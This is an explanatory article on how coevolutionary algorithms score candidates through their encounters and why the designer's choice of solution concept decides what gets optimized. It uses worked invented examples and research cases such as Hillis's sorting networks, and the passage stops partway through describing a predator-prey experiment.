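# Solution concepts in coevolutionary algorithms: choosing what is optimized

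## How coevolution scores candidates by their encounters

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method loosely modeled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, discards the worst and replaces them with altered copies of the rest. A coevolutionary algorithm does the same, but it scores each candidate by its encounters with other individuals that are also evolving. It might score a chess program by its games against other evolving chess programs, or a piece of software by how it handles inputs that a second population has evolved to make it fail.

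In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, a fitness function takes one candidate and returns a numerical score. If the candidates are delivery routes, the score might be total mileage. Selection gives better-scoring candidates more offspring. Variation makes the offspring differ from their parents, by mutation (small random changes) or recombination (splicing parts of two parents). Over many rounds, or generations, fitness tends to rise, although the search often stalls at a local optimum, a candidate that no small change improves even though better ones exist. The fitness function stays the same throughout, so anyone can tell whether a route from generation 3 is shorter than one from generation 300.

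*Co-optimization* (Service, 2008) describes coevolution as replacing the fitness function with an interaction function, which takes one individual from each population and returns the outcome of their meeting. A *learner* is an individual whose performance the designer wants to improve. A *test* is an individual used to evaluate learners, such as an opponent, an input or a scenario. The *outcome* G(L, T) is the result of learner L meeting test T, with higher numbers better for the learner.

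The outcomes fit in a table with a row for each learner and a column for each test. In the invented example below, 1 means the learner passes the test and 0 means it fails.

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | Learner's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| L2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| L3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| L4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Share of learners failing | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | |

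The last column and the last row hold the simplest scores: a learner gets the share of tests it passes, and a test gets the share of learners that fail it. *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution* (Yo and de Jong, 2007) compares this rule with several others. One of them weights each test by the inverse of the number of learners that pass it, so that a rare success is worth more. On the table above, that rule gives L1 0.57, L3 0.43, and L2 and L4 0.36 each. L3 rises from last to second because it is the only learner that passes T4. The sixteen outcomes are the same under both rules, so the ranking changes only because the designer picked a different formula. That choice ought to be based on a solution concept, which is a rule for which learners count as solutions.

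### One generation, step by step

With two populations, one of learners and one of tests, a generation runs like this:

1. The algorithm chooses which learners meet which tests. It can run every pairing, as Yo and de Jong did with 100 learners and 64 tests (6,400 encounters), or only a sample.
2. It runs the encounters and writes each outcome into the table. If it sampled, many cells stay blank.
3. It turns each row into a score for a learner and each column into a score for a test.
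4. It selects parents within each population. Learners compete with learners for offspring, and tests with tests.
5. It copies the parents, mutates the copies (and perhaps recombines them), and starts again with new learners facing new tests.

Theorists work with a simplified algorithm. In the model from *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Benford and Lehre, 2025), the algorithm uses the payoffs to pick one individual from each population, mutates both, adds the results to the next generation, and repeats until the new populations are full.

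Step 5 makes scores hard to compare across generations. If a learner averages 0.75 and its descendant averages 0.60 in the next generation, the descendant may be worse or the tests may be harder, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) describes an individual's fitness in this setting as an estimate based on samples from an evolving population. As a result, plotting fitness against time, the standard way to chart progress in evolutionary computing, is no longer informative. Picking out the best individual so far also becomes computationally demanding and subjective, as Benford and Lehre point out.

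A coevolutionary algorithm can use a single population when both sides of a game have the same moves. Its members play each other, so each is both a learner and a test for the others. Sorting programs and the lists they sort are different kinds of object, so they need separate populations.

Coevolutionary algorithms also differ in how individuals relate to each other. In competitive coevolution, one individual's success is another's failure. Test-based coevolution, which the encyclopedia entry *Test-Based Coevolution* (2017) defines as developing solutions and challenging tests for them at the same time, overlaps heavily with competitive coevolution but is not quite identical to it. In cooperative coevolution, the designer splits a problem into components and gives each component its own population. The algorithm scores an individual by joining it to collaborators from the other populations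 and measuring how good the complete solution is, as Angeles explains in *Use of Dynamic Pool Size to Regulate Selection Pressure*. Service notes that this form is the closest to ordinary optimization, since the aim is to find the team with the highest value.

### Hillis's sorting networks

Computer scientists mostly ignored coevolution until the early 1990s. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) credits the change to a single experiment on sorting networks, reported in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990). A sorting network is a list of instructions that stays the same whatever the data. Each instruction compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order, and a shorter list is better. For 16 numbers, the shortest known network had gone from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 63, then 62, and then 60,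 which Green reached in 1969.

Hillis began with ordinary evolution. He placed 65,536 networks on a grid, where they mated with near neighbours, and scored each by the share of a random sample of inputs that it sorted correctly. The better half supplied the next generation. To help the search, he gave every network the same first 32 comparisons, which most of the best known networks share. The best result had 65 comparisons, no better than the 1962 figure. Hillis saw two problems. The population settled on a decent network and could not reach a better one without first getting worse. Also, after a few generations nearly every network passed nearly every test, so most of the computing time went to tests that barely distinguished the networks.

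To fix this, he let the tests evolve. He placed a second population on the same grid and called its members parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 inputs. A network was scored on the inputs of the parasite at its own grid site, and the parasite's score was the number of those inputs that the network failed to sort. In the terms above, the network is the learner, the parasite is the test, and each row of the table has one filled cell per generation.

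The best network from these runs had 61 comparisons, one more than Green's. Green's network was still the smallest known when Sergeev (2018) set out to explain how it is built in *Some comments on the structure of the best known networks*. Hillis gave two reasons why coevolution worked, one for each of his complaints. When a flawed network became common, parasites that exposed its flaw scored well and multiplied. Networks with that flaw then scored worse, which broke up the local optimum. Because the surviving parasites were those that found weaknesses, a handful of inputs was also enough to test each network.

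The experiment is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Hillis reports the best network from each method but not the number of runs. Some runs with parasites lasted tens of thousands of generations, while those without lasted at most 5,000. His encoding also could not represent a network with fewer than 60 comparisons, so the search could have matched the record but not beaten it.

Pagie and Mitchell, in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, ran a much tighter comparison. Their learners were cellular automata, each a row of 149 cells holding 0 or 1. Every cell repeatedly updates by a fixed rule, based on its own state and those of its three neighbours on each side. The task was to end up all 1s if the starting string had more 1s than 0s, and all 0s otherwise. The two conditions differed only in whether the starting strings evolved or were generated anew each generation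 by a fixed random procedure. With evolving strings (coevolution), 86 of 100 runs reached a high-quality strategy, compared with 2 of 100 with random strings (plain evolution).

They also found a mechanism. Mediocre automata used a shortcut, treating any long block of 1s as a sign that 1s were in the majority, and likewise for 0s. The evolving strings came to contain misleading blocks far more often than expected by chance, so the shortcut no longer scored well. However, the random strings were fairly easy, and the shortcut scores well on them, so some of the gap may come from a weak comparison. Pagie and Mitchell also saw signs that targeting weaknesses in this way can make the winning strategies less general.

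### Reasons to let the tests evolve

One reason is that there are too many tests to run. A 149-cell automaton has 2^149 possible starting strings, about 7 × 10^44, and Pagie and Mitchell's experiment tested each automaton on nine of them per generation. To study the effect of sampling, Yo and de Jong shrank the same task to 9 cells, which gives only 512 strings, few enough to test exhaustively. They compared evolution on all 512 strings with coevolution on 64 at a time, judging both by performance on the full set. For the same number of encounters, every version of coevolution did better, most clearly early on. So evolved tests can be useful even when running the complete set is feasible.

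The other reason to score candidates by their encounters is that no fitness function is available. *Coevolutionary Principles* (Popovici, Bucci and colleagues, 2012) defines the field's problems as those for which no function for evaluating potential solutions is present or known. Games are the obvious example, since the quality of a poker strategy can't be measured without opponents. Benford and Lehre list poker, backgammon and StarCraft II among the applications, along with network defence and the detection of tax evasion.

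*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) applies coevolution to program writing. A language model writes a population of programs and a population of tests from a problem description, and every program is run on every test to fill a pass/fail table. A test may be wrong, by demanding an incorrect answer, which was not a problem for Hillis because whether a list is sorted is never in doubt. The algorithm therefore estimates the probability that each program and each test is correct, and updates these estimates from the table. A test's estimate rises when programs that are probably correct pass it, which is close to the reverse of Hillis's scoring. The one to three worked examples in the problem statement act as fixed tests that keep the two populations from converging on the same mistakes. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the method beat the strongest rival system by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage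 points, depending on the language model.

This arrangement can also be used without evolution. *Code-A1* (2026) trains a code-writing model and a test-writing model against each other by reinforcement learning, which adjusts each model toward higher reward instead of breeding a population. A code model trained on the resulting tests averaged 56.75%, about the same as the 56.23% for one trained on human-written tests.

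### Cycles and mixed strategies

On the 149-cell task, many coevolutionary runs cycle. Suppose most automata answer "majority 0" whatever the string. Strings of mostly 1s then score well and spread, and automata that always answer "majority 1" spread in response. Strings of mostly 0s then return, followed by the automata that always answer "majority 0". Biologists call this kind of change without progress Red Queen dynamics. Pagie and Mitchell's grid made the cycling temporary, and the runs had room to improve because some automata perform better than both of these kinds.

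In rock-paper-scissors there is nowhere better to go. With 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the outcome table is:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

This is a *zero-sum game*, meaning the two players' payoffs add up to zero in every encounter. It also shows *intransitivity*, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Every row sums to zero, so the three moves tie when scored by their average payoff.

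Average scores against a population rank rock, paper and scissors, but the ranking changes as the population does. If 60% of the population plays rock, 30% paper and 10% scissors, then paper scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, while rock scores −0.2 and scissors −0.3, so selection favours paper. Once paper has reached 60%, with the other two at 20% each, scissors leads with 0.4 and paper drops to 0. Each change is an improvement against the current opponents, yet the sequence still leads back to rock.

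A player must be unpredictable to avoid being beaten. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over individuals, from which the player draws a new individual for each encounter. If one player draws individual i with probability p_i and the other draws j with probability q_j, the expected outcome is the sum of p_i q_j G(i, j) over all pairs. A mixture of half rock and half paper can still lose on average, since its expected outcome against paper is −0.5. A mixture of one third each of rock, paper and scissors has an expected outcome of exactly 0 against every opponent, mixed or not. No individual that always plays the same move can match that, and an algorithm that returns only its single best individual cannot return the mixture.

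## Why encounters alone do not say what is being optimized

The rock-paper-scissors table lists every outcome in the game, but it doesn't determine whether an algorithm should return one move, a mixture of moves or all three. In his 2004 doctoral thesis, *Solution Concepts in Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Sevan Ficici argued that outcomes don't provide a ranking until the designer supplies a rule for what counts as a solution. Service restates parts of this argument formally. Ficici also claimed that many of the failures people blame on coevolution happen because the algorithm follows a different rule from the one its designer intended.

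A fitness function gives each candidate one number, so candidates can be ranked directly. An outcome table gives each learner a row of numbers. If one learner's row is higher in every column, that learner is clearly better. But if each learner does better on some tests, comparing them requires a rule for how much a gain on one test is worth against a loss on another. Coevolutionary algorithms select by aggregating the outcomes of encounters, as Popovici and colleagues put it, so whoever writes the aggregation formula chooses that rule, knowingly or not.

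### What a solution concept fixes

A solution concept specifies what form a solution takes and which things of that form are solutions. Given the learners, the tests and the outcomes G, it defines a set K of configurations (Service's word for anything that could be a solution) and a subset S of K containing the actual solutions. For Hillis, a configuration was one sorting network. In rock-paper-scissors it can be a probability distribution over moves, and in cooperative coevolution it is a team with one member from each population.

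Below, L is a learner, L′ any rival learner and T a test.

| Solution concept | Form of a solution | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Best on every test | One learner | G(L, T) ≥ G(L′, T) for every L′ and every T |
| Maximum expected utility | One learner | The average of G(L, T) over a stated distribution of tests is at least that of every L′ |
| Best worst case (maximin) | One learner | The lowest G(L, T) over all tests is at least the lowest G(L′, T) of every L′ |
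| Nash equilibrium | A mixed strategy for each player | No player raises its own expected payoff by changing strategy alone |
| Pareto set | A set of learners | The set holds exactly the learners that no other learner dominates |

One learner dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one.

Benford and Lehre define a problem as two sets of strategies, two payoff functions and a solution concept, so two problems with identical payoffs are still different if their solution concepts differ. They put no conditions on the concept, so even an arbitrary or silly one yields a valid problem. They then limit most of their results to concepts that match an ordinary idea of good play, a restriction that does not follow from the payoffs.

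### One table, five answers

Here is an invented example with four learners and three tests.

| | t1 | t2 | t3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.33 | 3 |

If all three tests count equally, A maximizes expected utility, with (9 + 9 + 0)/3 = 6. Among single learners, B has the best worst case because it never gets less than 4.

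Comparing the rows in pairs gives the Pareto set. B dominates D because it wins on t1 and t2 and ties on t3. Nothing dominates A or C, because A has the highest outcome on t1 and C has the highest on t3. Nothing dominates B, because A does worse than B on t3, and C and D do worse than B on t1. The Pareto set is therefore {A, B, C}.

A learner that was best on every test would have to match A's 9 on t1 and C's 9 on t3. None does, so this concept has no solution here. Service notes that the same is true of many real problems, where doing better on some tests means doing worse on others.

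Finding the Nash equilibrium requires assuming a zero-sum game between a player who chooses learners and an opponent who chooses tests. Suppose the first player draws A with probability p and C otherwise. The expected outcome is 9p on t1 and t2, and 9(1 − p) on t3. The opponent will pick a test with the lower expected outcome, so the best p makes the two equal. This gives p = 1/2 and an expected outcome of 4.5 on every test.

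B and D can't improve on this. If the opponent puts half its weight on t3 and splits the other half between t1 and t2 in any way, A and C each average 4.5, B averages 4 and D averages 3.5. No single learner exceeds 4.5, so no mixture can, and any weight on B or D lowers the average. The equilibrium is half A and half C against tests with half their weight on t3, and its value is 4.5.

No single learner dominates B, but the half-and-half mixture beats it on every test, with an average score of 4.5 over many encounters against B's 4. Whether B belongs among the good answers therefore depends on whether the designer accepts mixtures as a form of solution. In any one encounter, though, the mixture may draw the wrong learner and score 0, so someone who faces a single encounter and must avoid a 0 would reasonably choose B.

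The answers also depend on which individuals the search has found so far. Service calls the set of individuals under consideration the context. Without A in the table, B has the best average and the best worst case, and playing B every time is the learners' Nash equilibrium strategy. The three rules therefore agree until the search finds A, even though they disagree on the full table. A designer who looked only at an early stage of the run could easily conclude that the choice of concept doesn't matter.

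### The test population as a hidden parameter

Even a uniform average depends on a judgment about what counts as a separate test. Every learner gets the same outcome on t1 as on t2, and A's clear lead in the original table comes from counting this one kind of difficulty twice. If the designer treats t1 and t2 as one test, A and C tie at 4.5, ahead of B at 4 and D at 3.5.

Now suppose the test population holds one copy of t1, one of t2 and three of t3. The averages become 18/5 = 3.6 for A, 4 for B, 27/5 = 5.4 for C and 3.6 for D. C moves from last to first, although no outcome in the table has changed.

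More generally, let w be the share of the test population that is t3. The averages are then:

- A: 9(1 − w)
- B: 4
- C: 9w
- D: 3 + w

A leads when w is below one half, and C leads when it is above. B never leads, because the better of A and C always averages at least 4.5. So a designer who wants the best worst case can't get it by averaging over the tests, whatever the mix. The other concepts don't depend on the mix this way. Repeating a column changes neither the lowest outcome in each row nor the dominance relations. At the Nash equilibrium, the opponent divides the same weight among more copies.

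In a coevolutionary algorithm, selection among the tests determines w, and the designer doesn't set it directly. Suppose the learners are 80% A and 20% C. They average 7.2 on t1 and 1.8 on t3, so tests that score by keeping outcomes low will shift toward t3. Once t3 makes up more than half of the tests, C outscores A and spreads. When C is common, t1 and t2 keep outcomes lower than t3 does, so they return, followed by A. An algorithm that averages over its current tests has a distribution of tests, as expected utility requires, but that distribution comes from its own population and keeps changing.

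### Intended and implemented concepts

The designer's *intended concept* can therefore differ from the *implemented concept*, which is what scoring and selection favour. The Encyclopedia of Machine Learning's *Solution Concept* (2010) advises designers to consider whether the two correspond, and equates the implemented concept with the set of individuals the algorithm can converge to.

Even when the designer names a solution concept, the algorithm may optimize something else. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* evolves attackers and defenders of a simulated computer network, and lists its solution concept among the experimental settings as "Mean Expected Utility". Each population has ten members, and every member of one meets every member of the other. The mean is therefore taken over the ten opponents in that generation, not over attackers or defenders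 in general. The paper also describes competitive coevolution as a minimax search, which concerns the worst case rather than the mean. In the table above, a search for the best worst case ends at B, which is not the best choice under any average.

Copying the intended solution concept into the scoring formula isn't always the best way to reach it. Yo and de Jong judged their automata by the average over all 512 strings, although selection used only 64 at a time. The scoring rule that produced the best full average was weighted informativeness, which gives 70% weight to the average and 30% to *distinctions*. A test makes a distinction when one learner does better on it than another, and each distinction counts for less when more tests make it.

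In the table of four learners, t1 and t2 make the same six distinctions, so each gets half credit for them, a total of 3. No other test makes any of t3's five distinctions, so t3 scores 5. Rewarding tests this way helps to keep t3 in the population, and t3 is the only test that reveals A's weakness.

Weighted informativeness beat the plain average even though the plain average was the target. Yo and de Jong report p-values below 10^−10, but these overstate the certainty because they averaged ten runs per method and compared the curves generation by generation, although neighbouring generations of a run are far from independent.

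### How coevolution fails

Researchers have named four common failures. *Cycling* is the return of individuals that the search had earlier rejected as inferior. It can occur between two populations, without a circle of three individuals in either one. *The Road to Everywhere* (Miconi, 2007) describes this form: A1 beats B1, B2 beats A1, A2 beats B2, and B1 beats A2. The table above contains this pattern, since A does well on t1 but fails on t3, and C does the reverse.

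*Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) points out that cycles can also occur across generations. Every individual in generation k + 1 may be better than those in generation k, and those in k + 2 better than those in k + 1, yet generation k + 2 may be no better than generation k. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) notes that cycling also makes scores unreliable, since a strong strategy can look weak if it is evaluated at a bad phase of the cycle.

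*Forgetting* is the loss of an ability to beat some opponent. Cartlidge attributes it to individuals being rewarded only for outperforming their contemporaries. When an opponent disappears, selection no longer preserves the defence against it, and mutation can erode that defence. The opponent may then do well if it reappears, so forgetting can lead to cycling.

*Disengagement* occurs when one population is so much better than the other that every individual on the losing side gets the same score. Selection then can't distinguish between those individuals, so the losing population drifts. Tests that are far too easy have the same effect (*Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*, 2020).

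In *overspecialization*, learners improve at part of the task and neglect the rest. Cartlidge gives the example of a population of tennis players whose opponents have slow reactions. Hitting the ball harder wins points, so the players become more powerful over the generations while their agility, accuracy and stamina fall behind. The resulting players can't cope with a good all-round opponent.

*Substitution of the Fittest* (2021), drawing on work by Watson and Pollack, links three of these failures to features of the problem. Cycling is more likely when the outcomes are intransitive, overspecialization when the task has several objectives, and disengagement when the game favours one side. This suggests an alternative to Ficici's explanation, which is that some problems are hard for coevolution whatever solution concept the designer chooses.

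### How much the wrong concept explains

Cycling supports Ficici's view. Suppose the designer of the A, B, C, D example intends the uniform average. If the algorithm gives each test a fixed weight of one third, A scores 6 in every generation and C scores 3, so C can never replace A. No fixed average can produce a cycle, because it ranks learners by scores that don't change. *Substitution of the Fittest* is right about the problem feature, since cycling still requires the crossed outcomes of A and C. But they lead to cycling only when the algorithm uses an average whose weights change. If the designer instead intends a Nash equilibrium, the algorithm's output has the wrong form, because the solution is a mixture and the algorithm returns single learners.

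His explanation also fits overspecialization. A is the solution under the uniform average even though it scores 0 on t3, so calling it overspecialized presupposes some other solution concept. Likewise, the hard-hitting tennis players are the right solution if they will only ever face slow opponents. If the designer also cares about other opponents, scoring players against the current ones implements the wrong concept.

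Cartlidge makes a similar point about biology. Nature has no objective for a species to fall short of, so a biologist can't call a species overspecialized in this sense. He thinks experimenters who run a simulation just to see what happens are in the same position, and that without an idea of objective fitness they have no grounds to be disappointed with the results. He sees "only confusion" between having such an idea and lacking one.

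A moving average of recent opponents encourages forgetting, but an algorithm can also forget a solution that its scoring favours. Benford and Lehre study what happens after an algorithm has found a Nash equilibrium. They call the algorithm stable if, once a given share of all pairs (one individual from each population) are equilibrium pairs, it very probably keeps at least that share for a time that grows exponentially with population size. They prove that an algorithm of the kind they study is never stable if mutation is too strong.

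Mutation can move a population away from an equilibrium even while selection favours it, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose half of all pairs are equilibrium pairs, and selection alone would raise that share to 60%. If mutation leaves a pair intact with probability q, the share in the next generation is about 0.6q. This is above one half only if q exceeds roughly 0.83, so with stronger mutation the share falls.

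Under the encyclopedia's definition, which depends on where an algorithm can converge, such an algorithm doesn't implement the Nash equilibrium because it can't settle there. A defender of Ficici could make this reply, but it makes Ficici's claim nearly true by definition, since any algorithm that fails to reach and keep the intended solution has then failed to implement the intended concept. The claim is more informative if "implemented" refers to what scoring and selection favour, but then it is false in the case of excessive mutation.

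Disengagement fits his explanation least well. It can happen to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with a fixed test set because, as Cartlidge says, a set that is too easy or too hard may not distinguish good players from bad ones. It also depends on how finely the outcomes are measured. Miconi evolved simulated creatures that competed for real-valued scores and never saw a loss of gradient, because even in a hopeless population some members lost by less than others. With win-or-lose outcomes, the same creatures might all have scored zero, even though the intended solution concept could be the same.

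Disengagement can also occur because the intended solution concept is itself at fault. Adding a test t4 on which every learner scores 0 lowers the uniform averages to 4.5, 3, 2.25 and 2.5 but leaves their order and the Pareto set unchanged. But every learner's worst case is now 0, so all four tie under the worst-case concept. In the zero-sum game, the opponent can always play t4, so every mixture of learners is equally good. Even a perfect implementation of either of these two concepts would not favor A over D. The designer has to exclude impossible tests or choose a concept that tolerates them.

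Tests also need their own scoring rule. Every learner fails t4, so it gets the highest possible score and takes over the test population if tests are rewarded for making learners fail, but it scores nothing if they are rewarded for distinguishing between learners. Cartlidge's remedy for disengagement, reduced virulence, changes this rule so that tests no longer get the top score for defeating every learner. It does not change the solution concept intended for the learners.

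Ficici later qualified the idea that a correct implementation is enough. He found that whether an algorithm that periodically reports its best solution so far will report steadily better ones depends on the solution concept it implements. The concept behind the conventional coevolutionary algorithm does not guarantee this improvement. Service concludes from this that some concepts can be expected to produce the familiar failures even when they are implemented correctly.

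The claim is strongest for cycling and overspecialization, and weaker for forgetting. For disengagement, it is mostly a reason to look at how the tests are scored. The claim is still useful as a first check, because comparing the scoring rule with the intended solution concept takes much less time than a long run.

### Whether the current score is an objective

One could object that the algorithm still has an objective, the current score, because selection always favours the individuals that currently score highest.

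This is true within one generation. Over a whole run, a fixed objective would have to be a function f of the learner alone, with f(L) greater than f(L′) whenever L outscores L′. Cartlidge points out that an ordinary fitness function meets this condition. The number of offspring a candidate leaves depends on its competition, but the fitter of two candidates tends to do better against any competition. In coevolution, the order of two learners' scores can reverse. A outscores C when t3 is rare, but C outscores A when t3 is common. No function f can meet the condition here, because f(A) would have to be both greater and less than f(C).

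The algorithm does not, in general, maximize the average score of the whole population either. When the members of one population play rock-paper-scissors against each other, every point that one wins another loses, so the average is zero whatever the mix. In the earlier example of 60% rock, 30% paper and 10% scissors, the three moves contribute −0.12, 0.15 and −0.03 to the average, which sum to zero. Selection changes that population a great deal, but the average stays at zero.

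If a run ever returns to an earlier mix of individuals, no measure of that mix, even one less obvious than the average, can have risen in every generation, because it would be back at its old value. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* describes idealized models of strictly competitive, intransitive games that behave much like this. The frequencies of the strategies keep circulating, and the dynamics don't draw them to a resting point.

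Some coevolutionary runs come close to having a fixed objective. In the table, B never scores below D, whatever the tests, because it dominates D. The whole ranking is also stable as long as t3 makes up less than three eighths of the tests. Within that range, the order is A, B, D, C in every generation, the same as under the uniform average. The scores still change, but selection works as if the designer had written down a fixed function. For ranking purposes, a run has a fixed objective only if it stays within such a range.

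Yo and de Jong measure the closeness directly by computing, in each generation, the correlation between the learners' current scores and their averages over all 512 strings. In ordinary evolution on the full set, the correlation is 1 by construction. In coevolution it varies, and in a single run it can be negative for some generations, when selection tended to favour automata that were worse by the intended measure. Coevolution still did better overall, so a search can succeed even if its score is a poor guide at times. The correlation can be computed only after someone has chosen the full average, or another fixed standard, to compare the current score with.

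Keeping old opponents makes the score steadier. In Rosin and Belew's *Hall of Fame*, each new individual meets past champions of the other population as well as the current one. With outcomes between 0 and 9, adding one champion to 99 others can change a learner's average by at most 0.09. Miconi observes that the algorithm therefore gradually approaches ordinary evolution with a fixed fitness function. But that function is the average outcome against the champions this run happened to produce, and another run would produce different ones.

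Nolfi and Floreano tried this with coevolving predators and prey, in experiments that Miconi reviews. Adding a Hall of Fame made individuals significantly more successful against their own ancestors, but in some conditions they lost to individuals evolved without one. Nolfi and Floreano attribute these losses to the permanent gallery of old opponents, which they say reduces the variety of challenges that new individuals face. Selection for success against ancestors had largely worked, but success against separately evolved opponents is a different standard.

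## Maximum expected utility: the best average over tests

Success against ancestors and success against separately evolved opponents are both averages, and they differ only in which opponents the average covers. Maximum expected utility requires the designer to settle that question. The concept picks the learner L that maximizes

E[G(L, T)] = Σ D(T) · G(L, T)

where D is a probability distribution over tests and the sum runs over every test T. If each outcome is 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and D gives every test the same weight, the solution is the learner that passes the most tests.

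In *Bridging Supervised Learning and Test-Based Co-optimization*, Popovici (2017) calls the equal-weight version "maxiavg" and illustrates it with a network of water pipes. The designer has a limited number of automatic valves, which close around a break so that the rest of the network keeps its pressure. A learner is a placement of the valves, a test is a pattern of damage, and the outcome depends on how many places still get water.

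As in the A, B, C, D table, equal weights are not neutral here. A network of 100 pipes has 100 possible single breaks and 4,950 possible double breaks. An equal-weight average over them gives double breaks 98% of the weight, although single breaks are presumably far more common. A designer who cares about the water supply in a typical year would weight each pattern by how often it happens, and might choose a different placement.

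The ranking can flip in the same way on the 9-cell majority task, even between two reasonable ways of choosing strings. In an invented example, automaton X fails half of the strings with four 1s and half of those with five, while automaton Y fails every string with two or seven 1s. Both pass everything else. If all 512 strings count equally, X passes 75% and Y passes 86%. If the designer instead picks the number of 1s first, with 0 to 9 equally likely, and then a random string with that many 1s, X averages 90% and Y averages 80%.

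The ranking of players also depends on the values assigned to outcomes. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, a player that wins half its games and loses the rest has the same average as one that always draws. Under football's scoring of 3, 1 and 0, the first player averages 1.5 and the second 1.

### Estimating the average from current opponents

As Popovici stresses, the function to maximize is the average over tests, not the result of any one encounter, and computing it for even a single learner may be infeasible. Checking a sorting network for 16 numbers takes 65,536 tests, even using the fact that a network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s sorts every sequence. Those tests are quick, but an encounter that requires simulating water flow can take hours.

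An algorithm estimates a learner's average score from a sample of tests. If it draws the tests independently from D, the sample average is unbiased, meaning it's right on average over many samples. For a learner that truly passes 75% of tests, the standard error with 64 tests is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 64), or about 5 percentage points. Four times as many tests would halve it. Using the same sample for every learner usually makes comparisons between them more precise, because an unusually hard sample tends to lower all their scores.

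Selection among the tests breaks this. The current opponents then come from some other distribution Q, and the estimate for L is off by

Σ (Q(T) − D(T)) · G(L, T)

on average. This error differs between learners, so it can change their order. Suppose the designer wants the average that counts each number of 1s equally, under which X is better. While X is common, strings with four or five 1s defeat it most often, so they multiply. Against a population made up only of such strings, X scores 50% and Y scores 100%. Running more encounters doesn't help, since the trouble is which tests are there.

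Statisticians correct this kind of bias by weighting each test by D(T)/Q(T). The correction works only if Q gives some weight to every test that matters, and a coevolving population has usually lost most of those tests.

In the cyber-defence experiments in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, the best score can fall from one generation to the next because the adversaries change, even though the algorithm carries its best team forward unchanged. Coevolved teams also earned lower rewards than teams trained against a fixed adversary. But the two kinds of team faced different opponents, and the experiments included no test on opponents from outside the training, so the lower rewards don't show that the coevolved teams were worse.

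### Objective fitness correlation

De Jong (2007), in *Objective Fitness Correlation*, proposed the measure that Yo and de Jong tracked in each generation, the objective fitness correlation (OFC). If s_i is learner i's score in selection and o_i is its average over all tests, then

OFC = Σ(s_i − s̄)(o_i − ō) / √[Σ(s_i − s̄)² · Σ(o_i − ō)²]

where s̄ and ō are the population means. A value of 1 means that selection ranks the learners exactly as the intended average would. At 0 the score carries no linear information about the average, and below 0 it tends to favour the worse learners. For the A, B, C, D table with three copies of t3 among five tests, the OFC is −0.58.

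De Jong applied the OFC to three scoring methods and found that it varies substantially during a run. Periods of high OFC coincided with periods when the learners really were improving, as one would hope. But a correlation over the whole population is a fairly coarse measure, because selection depends mostly on the top scorers, and a population can have a high OFC even when its top scorer was just lucky. The OFC is also undefined when every learner gets the same score, as happens in disengagement.

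The larger obstacle is that computing o_i requires running every test, which coevolution is meant to avoid. Yo and de Jong could run them all because there were only 512 test strings. Each cell in their automata responded to itself and two neighbours on either side, so a rule was a string of 32 bits. They ran each method ten times for 200 generations. The exhaustive baseline took 51,200 encounters per generation and coevolution 6,400, so coevolution could run eight generations with the encounters the baseline needed for one.

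Two of their four scoring methods for coevolution were plain scores: the share of tests passed, and the version that gives extra credit for passing tests that are rarely passed. The other two were weighted informativeness and average informativeness, a simpler variant that gives every distinction the same credit however many tests make it.

In every version, the OFC began high because the initial tests were a random sample of the 512 strings, and it fell as selection moved the populations away from that sample. It stayed highest under weighted informativeness, the method that produced the best automata. That method improved as much per generation as the exhaustive baseline with an eighth of the encounters, while the other three methods improved more slowly.

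Giving credit for distinctions probably helps by keeping the test population varied, and so closer to a fair sample. But Yo and de Jong scored learners and tests by the same formula, so their experiment can't separate the effect on the tests from the effect on the learners. They also chose the 30% partly based on pilot runs.

The results only partly carried over to 11 cells (2,048 strings). The other three methods produced best automata of similar quality, although both informativeness methods still ranked above both plain scores by OFC. On a different task, deciding whether six bits contain an odd number of 1s, the exhaustive baseline beat every version of coevolution and the OFC showed no clear pattern, though weighted informativeness was still the best of the four coevolutionary methods. One of several reasons Yo and de Jong suggest is that the learners were now tree-shaped programs while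 the tests were still bit strings, so identical settings for both populations no longer made sense. Another possible reason is that six bits allow only 64 inputs, which leaves coevolution few evaluations to save.

### Predators and prey

With robots, nobody can run every test, so the designer has to decide what "all opponents" should mean. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) evolved simulated predator robots to catch prey robots in a walled arena three metres across. A predator scores higher the sooner it touches its prey, and the prey's score is 1 minus the predator's.

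They chose expected utility over the alternatives for practical reasons. They argued that a Nash equilibrium strategy does not necessarily perform well. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equal mixture averages 0 against someone who always plays rock, while paper averages 1. They also argued that Pareto methods work only when outcomes are deterministic and often involve too many objectives to search.

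Their method keeps 80 predators and 80 prey, and works in phases of 100 generations. When it's the predators' turn to evolve, a phase goes as follows:

1. Every prey has a list of 80 results, one against each predator. The algorithm groups prey with similar lists until it has ten groups of eight, and takes the best prey from each group.
2. For each of these ten prey, it picks the predator that does best against it.
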